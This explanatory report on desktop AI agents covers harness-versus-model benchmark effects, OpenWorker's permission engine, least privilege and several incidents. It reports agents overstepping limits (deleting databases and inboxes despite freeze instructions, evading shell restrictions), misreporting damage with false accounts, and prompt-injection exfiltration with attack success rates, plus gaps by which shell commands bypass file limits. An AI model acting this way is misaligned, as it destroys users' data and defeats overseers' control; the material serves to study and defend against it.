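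Renting an open-weight model avoids the memory problem but adds another variable, because different companies may run the same model with different software or precision. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these companies, tests for such differences. Its *τ²-Bench* page describes a customer service test that gives every host the same tasks, step limit and grading. OpenRouter also uses the results to decide where to send requests that involve tools. It has a commercial interest in showing that this routing helps, but the test addresses a real problem. If the host can change between requests, the user may be running a slightly different agent each day without having changed any setting.

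### The same model in a different harness

*WildClawBench* (2026) tested 19 models in OpenClaw, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 62.2%. It then ran four models in several harnesses. Scores for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro differed by 18 percentage points between Claude Code and Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent was the best harness for three of the four models. The researchers attribute such differences to how each harness runs the agent loop, describes its tools, manages the conversation and recovers from faulty output.

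Older results from Princeton show a similar effect on CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents reproduce the results of published research using its code and data. Claude Opus 4.1 got 51.1% of the tasks right in CORE-Agent, a harness built for that test, and 35.6% in a general-purpose harness. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse in both, scoring 42.2% and 33.3%.

These scores understated Claude Opus 4.5's ability. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later ran it in a harness based on Claude Code, where it scored far higher than it had with CORE-Agent, and higher still after the researchers corrected some grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved. Because part of the improvement came from the corrected grading, it doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. Still, a user who had tried Claude Opus 4.5 only in the older harnesses could easily have rejected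 a model that was capable of the work.

| Change | What stayed the same | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B to GPT-5.5 (ClawArena) | OpenClaw | 4.5 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash to GPT-5.5 (ClawArena) | OpenClaw | 29.5 points |
| Two cheapest models to the top models (RealClawBench) | Test protocol | More than 20 points |
| Between Claude Code and Hermes Agent (WildClawBench) | MiMo V2 Pro | 18 points |
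| General harness to CORE-Agent (CORE-Bench Hard) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.6 points |
| General harness to CORE-Agent (CORE-Bench Hard) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.9 points |

Changing the harness can therefore matter more than switching from one strong model to another, but less than moving from a weak model to a strong one. This ranking is rough because the benchmarks contain different tasks and the 18-point figure is an extreme case. A user whose small local model often fails will probably gain most from a better model. Someone who already uses one of the strongest models may gain more from clearer tool descriptions or better handling of long conversations, both of which they can change in an open-source harness.

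Separating the two effects is harder than the table suggests, because a new harness often changes how the model reaches its tools. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) moved a test called ClawEval into three other harnesses. ZeroClaw accepted the test's tools directly, but in OpenClaw and Codex the model had to call each tool through the command line, using a description in a text file. If a model did worse in Codex, the cause could be the harness itself or this indirect way of calling tools.

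Compatibility between a model and an agent can vary too. ClawArena reports that Anthropic's models would not work with OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code instead, but WildClawBench and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) both give results for Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw. A pairing that works on one user's set-up may therefore not work on another's.

A fault in the harness can also look like a weakness in the model. When Princeton University audited the harness it had used for GAIA, it found that agents had failed every task involving an Excel file because a software component was missing. Other faults made the agents look better than they were. The agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and some went straight to websites that hosted copies of the test. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing the final results, but few office users would examine their harness so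 closely before blaming the model.

All these harness comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a better harness also makes an agent more consistent or its confidence more informative. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat their reliability tests in Claude Code and Codex, which would help answer that question.

### What to test after switching models

A user who switches models should first rerun a fixed set of past tasks with known good results, keeping the harness, tools and instructions the same. If the instructions change along with the model, the user can't tell which change affected the results. The set should include both messy and easy cases, and each task needs at least three runs, since a single run can't reveal inconsistency.

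A higher total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old model got 40 of 50 customer briefs right and the new one gets 44. The new model may have corrected seven of the old failures but failed on three briefs that the old model got right. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so it is far from certain that the new model is better. The three new failures still need attention, because the manager may have stopped checking those customers' briefs closely.

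A small test set can give scores close to those of a much larger one if its tasks are chosen well. Claw-SWE-Bench includes a set of 80 tasks intended to represent its full 350. On six combinations of harness and model that were not used to choose the 80, the scores on the two sets never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. But the researchers had results from many earlier runs to guide their choice. If an office picks 50 briefs at random and finds 80% of them correct, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

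When the underlying model is replaced, confidence ratings need to be tested again, even if accuracy has clearly improved. A manager may have learned from the old model that briefs rated below 70% usually contain mistakes and that the rest are safe to skim. If the new model rates everything above 90%, as it might, she would skim every brief, including the bad ones. To set a new rule, she would have to compare the new model's ratings on the test tasks with its results.

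The test should also include requests as people really write them. If three colleagues use the agent, each can phrase the same task in their own words, typos included. The user should try a missing file and a web service that doesn't respond, then check whether the agent reports the problem or invents material to fill the gap. From the harness's records, the user can see how many tool calls it rejected and how much the number of steps varied between runs. A model that needs three times as many steps as another for the same tasks may be too slow or expensive even if its briefs are good.

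Written instructions also need retesting when the model changes. An instruction such as "Never include contract prices in a team message" may work with one model and fail with the next, whereas a permission that blocks every route to the price list will work with both. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automated tests that compare all the reliability properties before and after each update, with an alert if any changes significantly.

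The same tests are worth repeating after other changes that can affect the agent's behaviour, such as a different host, a more heavily compressed copy of the model, or a new version of the harness. Some of these changes happen without the user doing anything. A company may update a model without changing its name, or a routing service may switch hosts. Choosing a dated version and a fixed host, where the service allows it, makes unexpected changes less common. Where it doesn't, rerunning a few of the test tasks every week or two would give the user a chance to notice a change before it affects a customer brief.

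## How does OpenWorker decide whether an action may run?

OpenWorker's permission engine, which is part of the harness, applies the same rules to tool calls whichever model is used. It puts each call into one of four risk classes, according to the kind of effect the call could have. It then decides whether to run the call, refuse it or ask the user, based on the risk class, the mode the user has chosen and any exceptions the user has made.

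Yen (2026) quotes and explains the code for these rules in *OpenWorker 深度解析(三)*, the third part of a blog series on OpenWorker. The series covers the main version of the code in August 2026 (commit 01b6f83), and later versions may work differently. Rzeczpospolita's *Tak będzie wyglądać przyszłość AI. Chatbot odchodzi do historii* reported the same four classes and five modes at the launch in July, but not the order of the checks or the exceptions.

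### The four risk classes

- **read** covers actions with no side effects, such as opening a file, searching an inbox or fetching a web page.
- **write_local** covers changes to files on the user's computer.
- **exec** covers commands run through the shell, the program that carries out typed instructions to the computer.
- **external** covers effects outside the computer, such as a Slack message or a new calendar entry.

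To find a tool's class, the harness first looks for a setting on the user's machine. If there is none, it uses a built-in table, which puts four file-editing tools in write_local and the shell tool in exec. For every other tool, including more than 150 that work with outside services, it checks whether the developer marked the tool as needing approval. If so, the tool counts as external. Otherwise, it counts as a read.

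Earlier versions kept a list of risky tool names inside the permission engine. A developer who added a new file-writing tool had to update that list, and Yen points out that forgetting would silently open a security hole. Declaring the risk on the tool makes this less likely, but the last fallback leaves a similar hole. If a developer adds a tool that edits customer records and forgets to mark it, the harness will treat it as a read and run it without asking, even in modes that are supposed to be read-only.

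Other parts of the harness use safer defaults when information is missing. *OpenWorker 深度解析(二)* (Yen, 2026), the previous part of the series, shows that tools with no declared risk run one at a time, while known low-risk tools can run in parallel. Any part of the harness that cannot reach a person refuses every action that needs approval. Treating unmarked tools as external would be more consistent with these defaults, but it would cause some unnecessary approval prompts.

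The hole matters less for tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, because OpenWorker gives these tools a cautious default. Users can relax it for a source they trust. Only the user can change this setting, so a downloaded persona (a ready-made agent profile) can't lower the risk class of its own tools.

### The five modes and the order of the checks

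**Interactive** is the default mode and asks before any action other than a read, unless the user has made an exception. **Auto** doesn't ask. **Custom** works like interactive mode but also runs any tool on a list the user has written without asking. **Discuss** and **plan** are both read-only, and the permission engine enforces them identically, but the harness gives the model different instructions in each. In discuss mode, the instructions are to describe a change in the chat without attempting it. In plan mode, they are to explore and then propose a plan.

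The permission engine goes through these checks in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. In discuss or plan mode, it refuses everything except reads, without asking.
2. If a file-writing call names a path outside the folders where the agent may write, it refuses the call.
3. It runs reads.
4. In auto mode, it runs everything else.
5. It runs a shell command if the command is on the allowlist or the user has allowed it for the session.
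6. It runs a tool that the user has allowed for the session, unless the tool belongs to a connector such as Slack.
7. It runs an external action that a standing rule covers.
8. In custom mode, it runs the tools on the user's list.
9. It asks the user about anything left.

| Mode | read | write_local | exec | external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss | Runs | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Plan | Runs | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
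| Interactive | Runs | Asks, unless allowed for the session | Asks, unless on the allowlist or allowed for the session | Asks, unless a standing rule or session permission applies |
| Auto | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Custom | Runs | As interactive, but listed tools run | As interactive, but listed tools run | As interactive, but listed tools run |

In every mode, the harness refuses a file-writing call that names a path outside the permitted folders.

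Every OpenWorker user starts with the same defaults for which actions need approval, but can change them by choosing a mode, adding exceptions or giving a tool a different risk class. Custom mode needs particular care because check 6 stops a user from allowing a connector's tools for a whole session, but check 8 has no such restriction. If the sales manager put the Slack tool on her custom list, the agent could post to any channel it could reach.

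Three kinds of request skip the permission engine: a question to the user, a request for access to another folder, and a proposed plan. The user has to answer each of these anyway, so a second prompt would add nothing.

A plan should state what the agent will change, in which files, and how it will check the result. If the user rejects the plan, the agent revises it using their feedback. If they approve it, the agent carries it out in the same session, so it keeps everything it learned while exploring. The user's control after that depends on which mode the session switches to. In interactive mode, the agent would still ask for approval before each write, but in auto mode, it would not ask again after the user approved the plan.

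### Path limits

Auto mode can't override the path limit because check 2 comes before check 4. If the manager has made only the customer folder writable, the file tools can't save a brief to her desktop in any mode. The harness rereads the list of folders at every check, so if she adds or removes a folder during a task, the change takes effect at the next tool call.

The limit applies only to file-writing tools, and only when the call names a path. A shell command that copies the brief to the desktop is in the exec class, so the permission engine lets it run in auto mode, though something else, such as the operating system, might still stop it. Tools that apply patches could also avoid the limit, because a patch usually names the files it changes inside its own text. If the call has no separate path, the check has nothing to compare with the list of folders.

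### Shell commands

An allowlist names commands that may run without approval. A programmer might add `git status`, which lists the files that have changed in a project. If the harness checked only how a command begins, it would also approve `git status && rm -rf ~`, which then deletes everything in the user's home folder.

OpenWorker checks a command in two steps before running it without a prompt. It first looks for characters that can join commands, pass output from one to another, redirect output to a file or place one command inside another. If it finds any, the user has to decide. Otherwise, it splits the command into words and requires the first words to match an entry in its list of allowed commands exactly. If `git status` is on the list, `git status -s` runs without a prompt, but `git statusfoo` doesn't.

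A joined command can still run if the user approves it, so the check adds at most an extra prompt. Some of those prompts will be for harmless commands, since even a bracket in a file name triggers one.

The check doesn't limit what may follow the matching words. An entry for `git` alone would also cover `git push --force`, which can overwrite colleagues' work in a shared project. The check also doesn't examine the contents of scripts. If the allowlist contains `python check_totals.py`, the user has allowed the file-writing tool for the session, and the script is in a writable folder, the agent could rewrite the script and run the new version, both without an approval prompt.

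A project folder can come with its own allowlist, but OpenWorker ignores it until the user marks the folder as trusted. Otherwise, anyone who shared a folder could decide which commands ran on the recipient's computer. The August code applies the same condition to MCP settings. This may be a response to user reports that some configuration files could start programs before a folder was trusted, though Yen doesn't make that connection. Leiphone concludes from those reports that permission checks covering only the model's tool calls will miss some of what runs, because an agent system can also start programs when it reads its settings, loads a plugin or sets up a connector.

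### Standing rules

A standing rule in OpenWorker lets one automation, such as a scheduled weekly briefing, use one tool on one exact target without asking for approval. The action must be external, the tool's developer must have declared which detail of the call identifies the target, and the call must include that detail. The manager could let her weekly briefing post to `#sales`, but she couldn't write a rule for every channel that starts with "sales". If the agent tried to post to `#general`, it would still have to ask. The harness records which rule allowed each action, so she can later find out why a message went out at night.

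Shell commands can't have standing rules because they have no separate field for a target, like the channel field in a message to `#sales`. A shell command is a single line of text that might do almost anything. Yen suggests that OpenWorker could relax this restriction if commands ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could do less damage.

Shell commands run without asking in auto mode or when they are on the allowlist, so the code comment that sums up this policy as "shell asks forever" is true only of standing rules. When a prompt appears, the user can allow the action once, always allow the tool, always allow that exact command, or refuse. The session check excludes connectors but not the shell, so choosing "always allow the tool" for a shell command would presumably let every later command in the session run.

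A rule that names an exact target stops the agent from posting to the wrong channel, but it doesn't restrict the message's content. Yen argues that naming the target is what makes automatic approval safe, yet if the weekly briefing gives last year's contract value for Hartmann, the harness will post it to `#sales` without asking anyone.

### A worked example

Suppose the manager uses interactive mode to ask the agent to compare three customers. The agent has to read their files, write a report, run a script that checks the totals and post a summary to Slack. She has made the customer folder writable and hasn't set up any exceptions.

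| Step | Class | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three customer files | read | All three run without a prompt | Interactive mode always runs reads |
| Save `comparison.md` in the customer folder | write_local | Asks | The path is allowed, but she hasn't allowed the tool for the session |
| Run `python check_totals.py` | exec | Asks | The command isn't on the allowlist |
| Post the summary to `#sales` | external | Asks | No standing rule covers the channel |

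The six tool calls produce three prompts. If the agent tried to save the report on her desktop instead, the harness would block the call without prompting her, though the agent could then request access to that folder. If she chose "always allow the tool" when the agent saved the report, it could edit any file in the customer folder without another prompt for the rest of the session. The same choice for Slack would not prevent a prompt for a second post, because check 6 excludes connectors.

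When a model requests several tool calls at once, the harness gets a decision on each of them before it runs any. Reads then run in parallel, while other actions run one at a time in the order the model gave. Yen favours this arrangement because the user sees everything the agent is about to do and doesn't have to alternate between approving and waiting.

The drawback is that the user may approve a step before seeing the previous step's result. If the model requests the script and the Slack post together, the manager has to approve the post before the script has checked the totals. If the script then finds a wrong total, the harness still posts the message unless she presses Stop in time, because the model receives the results only after the whole group has finished. She can avoid this by refusing the post until she has seen the script's output, or by telling the agent to check the totals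 before it requests the post.

By default, the harness also stops a task after 12 passes through the loop, mainly because agents sometimes keep retrying a tool that has failed. One pass can include several reads, so a task can make more than 12 reads before it reaches the limit. But a comparison that took twenty passes, like the one with Hartmann's competitors described earlier, would stop unfinished unless the user raised the limit.

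### Unattended mode and the Inbox

Unattended mode is a separate switch that determines where OpenWorker sends requests for a decision when the user is away. It doesn't give the agent new permissions. If a scheduled task needs approval, the harness puts the request in an Inbox and the task waits. The Inbox also collects the agent's questions, plans and requests for folders, along with ordinary notifications. The user can answer in the app or through a connected service such as Slack. If two people answer the same request, the first answer counts.

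The switch and the mode can be used in any combination. In interactive mode, an unattended task stops at the first action that needs approval. In auto mode, no action needs approval, so an unattended task can run commands and send messages.

Approval requests survive a restart because the harness saves the conversation before it waits for an answer. The saved conversation ends with a tool call that has no result. Suppose the manager's computer restarts overnight and she approves the Slack post the next day. The harness reloads the conversation, finds the unfinished call and looks it up in the Inbox by its session and call numbers. Her answer is already there, so the harness posts the message and continues the task without asking again. If she had pressed Stop, the harness would have recorded the call as interrupted, and approving it later would do nothing.

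This method depends on the harness saving the result of every finished call. If the program crashed after Slack accepted the message but before the harness saved the result, the call would look unfinished and the harness might post the message twice. Yen acknowledges that recovery would need a different method if it depended on records held by outside services, such as transaction numbers.

A late approval can also be out of date. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, recommends that each approval cover one exact effect in one exact situation, and that software recheck the conditions before acting. OpenWorker does part of this. The saved call contains the exact message and channel, and the harness applies its permission rules again when the task resumes. But those rules can't detect whether the facts have changed. If the agent wrote the message at seven and a colleague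 corrected the contract value at noon, an approval at four would still send the old figure.

### Private data and wrong files

OpenWorker classifies reads as low risk because they change nothing, but they can still expose private information. When an agent opens a contract, the harness sends the text to the model, so another company receives it unless the model runs locally. Ng's *Agents on the Desktop* recommends that users with strict privacy needs choose a local model or a provider that keeps no data, and warns that a confidential document could lose its legal privilege through a small mistake.

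Other systems are stricter about reads. Mistral's Vibe Code normally asks before it reads outside the working folder, and Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a mode that asks before every read. OpenWorker instead relies on limiting what the agent can reach. Yen says an attempt to read a private key outside the permitted folders would fail. The permission engine's path check covers only writes, so the file tools must block such reads. Privacy filters can also hide some results, such as certain emails, from the model. Only the user can see how many results a filter has hidden, because the model might use the number to work out what they contained.

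Fetching a web page also counts as a read, even though it sends the page's address to whoever runs the site. An agent that had read the price list could put a price into that address, and the permission engine would allow the request without asking the user for approval. OpenWorker blocks addresses on the user's machine and private network, and it checks again each time a site redirects the request. According to a comment in the code, a site can still change where its name points between the check and the connection. The block is meant to protect the user's network and doesn't stop the agent from sending a price to a public website.

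The risk classes also don't depend on whether the agent is doing the work correctly. If the agent opens last year's Hartmann file instead of this year's, the action is still a read, so it runs without a prompt. The manager's first chance to notice the mistake is the prompt to approve saving the report, and that prompt doesn't show which file the numbers came from.

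## How does the range of granted tools change what can go wrong?

When a user gives an agent another tool, the agent can finish more kinds of task, but the same mistake can also do more damage. Suppose the agent takes Hartmann's contract value from last year's file. If it can only read files and reply in the chat window, the manager sees a wrong number in a draft. If it can post to Slack, the sales team may quote that number to the customer. If it can also edit the customer database, it may overwrite the correct value, and the next person to look it up will have no reason to doubt the outdated number.

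The possible damage depends more on what each tool can do than on how many tools the agent has. A tool that looks up exchange rates adds almost no risk, while a shell is a single tool that lets the agent do nearly anything the user can do on the computer.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires, and only while the task lasts. For an agent, this means limiting what each tool can access and for how long, as well as how many tools the agent has.

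| What to limit | Broad access | Narrower access for the customer brief |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Everything in Slack and email, plus the shell | Search notes, read email, post one kind of Slack message |
| Folders | The manager's whole home folder | Read the customer folder, write to a drafts folder |
| Accounts | The manager's own login | A separate login that can't change customer records |
| Recipients | Any channel or address | `#sales` only |
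| Time | Until someone remembers to withdraw it | Until the brief is finished |

These limits don't replace one another. A folder limit won't stop an agent with the manager's login from changing records in an online database, because those records aren't in a folder on her computer.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, along with the backups stored with it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports the founder Jer Crane's account that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It used a root API token, a key with unrestricted access, to make the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A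 key that worked only in the staging environment could not have deleted the live database, whatever the model requested.

The easiest limit to neglect is how long a permission lasts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 had approval prompts and 14 let users write rules. Yet access tended to grow, because each "always allow" widened it and no system had a principled way to narrow it again. Users therefore have to remove old permissions themselves, perhaps at the end of each project.

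### What 290 reports of file damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without approval prompts.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, nearly all for coding. Most are GitHub issues, which users file to report software faults, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels.

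Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. In the first two groups, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% of these cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the report gave the outcome, 40% of users permanently lost at least some data.

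The researchers then looked for causes in all 290 reports. One report can have several causes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Source of the problem | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | Took a wrong action | 130 |
| | Did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| | Followed an attacker's text | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | A safeguard failed | 147 |
| | Fixed rules were too loose or too strict | 130 |
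| User review (105 reports) | Actions ran without a prompt | 80 |
| | The prompt was uninformative | 31 |

In 50 of the wrong actions, the model understood the task but overreached, meaning it did something the user's task hadn't asked for. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. A better model might overreach less often, but limiting which files the agent could delete would have reduced the damage regardless of the model.

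Among the 147 reports in which a safeguard failed, the most common problem, appearing in 77, was that limits on the file tools did not cover the shell. The harness would block its own file-reading tool from opening a protected file, and the agent would open the same file with a shell command. OpenWorker's path limit has a similar gap. The harness may look worse than the model here partly because the researchers could count one report against both, such as when a model deletes the wrong folder and the harness allows it.

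Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody saw the action before it ran. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do, such as a request to run `python3 setup.py` without showing the script's contents. The two counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both problems. Zhong and colleagues link automatic approval to the number of prompts, which can run to hundreds in one session.

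These reports are better evidence of how damage happens than of how often it happens. The numbers are not failure rates, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Users are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a damaged paragraph. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, possibly because Claude Code has more users or its users complain more.

They also suggest that users shouldn't rely on the agent to report the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results.

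### Instructions are not permissions

The deletion by Replit's coding agent, mentioned earlier, happened in July 2025 while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the system back, but he recovered it himself.

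When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked. That answer is just more model output, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent's access is much clearer. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that let it write to live data during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying this would prevent such a deletion "categorically". He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

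The second incident involved OpenClaw, the open-source agent system used in several of the benchmarks described earlier. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue sent two messages from her phone telling it to stop. They had no effect, so she ran to the computer and ended the program.

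The same set-up had worked when Yue tested it on a small "toy" inbox, and she later called it a "rookie mistake" to move on to her real one (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The likely cause of the failure is compaction, in which a harness shortens the older part of a long conversation to make room for new text. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened version probably lost the instruction to wait. A test on a small inbox could not have revealed this problem.

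Lemkin and Yue had both told the agent to wait for approval, but neither instruction stopped the next deletion. Discussing the OpenClaw case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) says that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A mail connection with permission to read but not delete would have prevented the agent from deleting Yue's emails, even after the model lost her instruction. OpenClaw offered to save her request as a permanent rule in a file that survives compaction, but this was a weaker remedy because the model could still have ignored the rule.

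Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction it had, and 28 in which compaction had removed the instruction. They point out that a better model alone can't solve the second problem, since no model can follow an instruction that is missing from its context.

Better models still sometimes ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's testing, that the model did so about as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one case during internal use, a near-final version was clearly told not to fetch web pages through the shell. It considered the rule, found a justification for breaking it, and fetched the page without telling the user. Anthropic saw attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but a harness without a shell, or with a shell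 cut off from the network, would have blocked every fetch through the shell.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the model treats as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. It can turn tools that seem harmless on their own into a serious risk.

Suppose the manager's agent can read the price list, read incoming email and send messages. A stranger sends her an email that asks for the price list. If the model treats this request as part of its task, it opens the price list and sends it to the stranger. The harness detects only a permitted read followed by a permitted message.

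The theft requires an agent that can access private data, read text from someone the user has no reason to trust, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents it. The stranger can't steal the prices through an agent that has no access to the price list, reads only files the manager wrote, or can't send anything outside the company.

The customer brief needs all three, since it draws on private notes, on outsiders' emails and websites, and on Slack. The manager could let the agent post only to `#sales`, but if it could also fetch any web page, it could still leak data through web addresses, as described earlier. She could instead have one agent read the web and another read the private notes. The second agent would still need protection, because the first agent's summary might include the stranger's instruction.

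An agent that can't send data outside the company can still cause other kinds of harm. In one test scenario, an assistant sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data has left the company.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

That scenario comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

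Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used office-style tools such as email (4.8% of attempts) than against coding agents (2.5%). Some attacks succeeded against all 13 models. The success rate was 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, which still gave way at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the link between scores on that test and resistance to attack was weak and could easily be chance. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more.

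Open-weight models generally did worse. The researchers collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on every model. About 53% succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. A user who runs a model locally to keep documents private may therefore be using one that a stranger can more easily manipulate by email. These results are for 2025 models, and newer open-weight models may do better.

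Anthropic's system card has more recent figures from an early 2026 Gray Swan benchmark, which measures how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
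| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This is pass@15 from the attacker's side, since one success in 15 attempts is enough. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Sol independently had a 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15). The measured 20% is lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

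Anthropic ran these tests and its own models came out best, so independent results would carry more weight. The results are also hard to check against other companies' figures. VentureBeat found that what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about prompt injection differs too much for quick comparisons to be reliable. Even one company's results depend on how the attack arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

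An office should expect lower rates than those in tests like these. In the competition, attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger emailing the sales manager would have to guess what her agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages and pages a day.

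The harness can make a larger difference than the model. Anthropic tested attacks on web browsing in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With no extra safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Anthropic then added one check on incoming text and another on outgoing actions, and no attack succeeded against either model. Someone who uses the same models in an open-source harness can't assume it includes those checks.

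No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% (3/129, a standard statistical upper limit). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI had said a few months earlier that the problem may never be fully solved. It makes sense to choose a resistant model and still keep the price list away from an agent that reads strangers' email.

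### Longer tool lists

Extra tools may also cause mistakes by making it harder to choose the right one. If an agent can see "update contact", "edit customer" and "change record", it has to work out from their short descriptions which one the manager means. The descriptions also take up space in the conversation, so a long list may trigger compaction sooner.

Yan's results show that tool descriptions can be ambiguous. She gave a language model the names and descriptions of 100 tools, many chosen because they were difficult, and asked what each could do. Its answers matched those of human reviewers on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the full set of actions for only 69%. Yan tested one tool at a time, so her results don't show how much worse an agent gets at choosing tools as the list grows.

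A user can measure the effect of extra tools by running the same twenty tasks with only the necessary tools and again with everything switched on. If the longer list leads to more wrong calls, removing the spare tools improves the agent's accuracy as well as limiting what it can access. But a short list gives no protection if it includes the shell. Zhong and colleagues note that some developers now favour agents whose only tool is a shell, which gives the model almost unlimited access.

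### Limiting access and what it costs

Yan summarises several systems that researchers have built to give agents narrower permissions. Progent creates rules about tools and the details of each call, so a rule could allow Slack messages to `#sales` and no other channel. AgentBound lists what each MCP server (a program that supplies tools to an agent) may access, much like a phone app's permissions. MiniScope uses the permissions that services already define. An email provider, for example, may have separate permissions for reading and sending mail. These systems mostly describe access in developers' terms, so a sales manager may not know which permission lets an agent delete a contact.

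A sandbox can prevent shell commands from bypassing the limits on file tools, because it restricts a program no matter which command started it. But in 41 of the 290 reports, sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as running tests or failed to protect the files inside them. Some harnesses offer to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off.

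Zhong and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such limits on 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file inside or outside the project folder. Their test software approved every request, so the results show how often each set-up interrupts the user and whether the work gets done, but not whether a person would have made good decisions.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
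|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI completed 92% of tasks inside the project folder but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its rules blocked access there. A user who wanted the agent to stay in the project folder would welcome many of these failures. Codex completed every task but needed nearly twice as many tool calls as Claude Code, because it tried commands in its sandbox first and reran them outside if they failed. Codex and Gemini CLI also ran different models from the other three set-ups, so permissions don't explain all of the difference.

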